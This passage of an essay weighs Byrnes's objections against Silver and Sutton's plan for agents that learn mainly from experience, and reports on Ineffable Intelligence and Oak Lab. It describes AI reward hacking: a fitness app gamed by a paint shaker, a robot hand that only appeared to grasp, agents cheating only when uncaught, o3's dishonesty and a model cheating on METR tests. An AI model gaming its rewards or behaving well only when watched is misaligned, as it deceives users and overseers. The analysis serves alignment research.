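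Byrnes disputes the idea, suggested by people's everyday experience, that an intelligent agent would pick up kindness from those around it. He argues that most people have innate drives to care about others and fit in, and that language models inherit much of their behaviour from imitating human writing. An agent that learns mainly from its own experience has neither source of kindness unless someone writes a reward that supplies it. Byrnes is trying to find such a reward and believes that one probably exists, but says that nobody has it yet.

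### How far feedback can go

The best answer to Byrnes is that users can correct more than the weights. Someone who finds their step counter on a paint shaker will complain, and the network could learn to credit steps only when heart rate rises with them. On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver similarly argued that a system attentive to human distress would change course once it began making too many paperclips, though he added that he didn't claim to have the answers. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games them, but they concede that such correction offers no guarantee.

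This works if the user notices the fault while they can still do something about it. An exhausted user will notice, but one whose app slightly overstates how much they sleep may miss the error and keep reporting satisfaction. The people judging the robot hand similarly failed to notice that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

Timing might also help. An agent's first attempts to cheat will be clumsy, so users will catch and penalise them before it can cheat well, and it may learn to avoid cheating altogether. But it may instead learn to avoid cheating only when it could be caught. As long as users catch every attempt, both policies earn the same reward, so training does not favour the honest one.

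A designer could also reward only what happens in the next hour, which would give the agent less reason to gather power for later. Byrnes thinks this might reduce the danger, but it would also remove much of the agent's ability to plan long-term, one of the proposal's main attractions.

Recent language models give some evidence about trial-and-error repair. In a comment under his post, Byrnes guessed that AI companies would very soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without any new ideas. In June 2026, more than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated often enough in METR's tests to make its time horizon hard to estimate. Repair seems to be harder than Byrnes guessed, which is also a problem for Silver and Sutton, who rely on it. But METR's tests don't show whether the newer model cheats more or less often than o3 did. Both models also learned from human text before they received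 any reward, so they are only a rough guide to agents that learn mainly from experience.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* quotes him comparing human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs, through its own experience and without pre-training. They work for Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, so their account is partly promotional.

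Most of Ineffable Intelligence's news so far has been about money, computers and staff. The company raised 1.1 billion dollars in April at a valuation of 5 billion. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google would provide its computing. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that three of the six had worked on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led AlphaStar's reinforcement learning and will lead the same work at Ineffable. The company confirmed the hires but declined to comment further, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether Byrnes's objections would apply to its rewards.

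If Ineffable trains its agents mainly in simulated worlds, someone will have to write the rewards for those worlds, as DeepMind's engineers did for Go. Sutton is sceptical of simulation and has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their view that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself. Such an agent would avoid a simulator's errors but could practise only in real time.

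### What would count against each side

Silver and Sutton predict that agents rewarded for measured results will find strategies that human raters would have missed, and that users can often correct faults in the reward as they appear. A researcher could test this by training one AI fitness coach on experts' ratings of its advice and another on measurements of its users. After a year, doctors would examine both groups of users for outcomes that neither coach had been trained on, such as injuries and blood pressure. If the second group were no healthier than the first, that would count against Silver and Sutton, and more so if the second group's measurements had improved while its health had not.

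Byrnes's prediction is harder to test. He expects reinforcement learning to produce better demonstrations and large profits, even without progress on alignment, until agents become capable enough to be dangerous. A successful product before that point would therefore be consistent with his prediction. A reward function that survived determined attempts to find a way around it would be evidence against him, and he has asked Silver to publish a reward function in enough detail for others to make those attempts.

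Researchers could also give a capable agent an easy way to fake its readings and make it appear that nobody would find out. If an agent trained only on experience repeatedly left the readings alone, Byrnes's view would become less likely. But an agent that suspected a test would behave the same way, so the researchers would also need a way to learn why it hadn't faked them.
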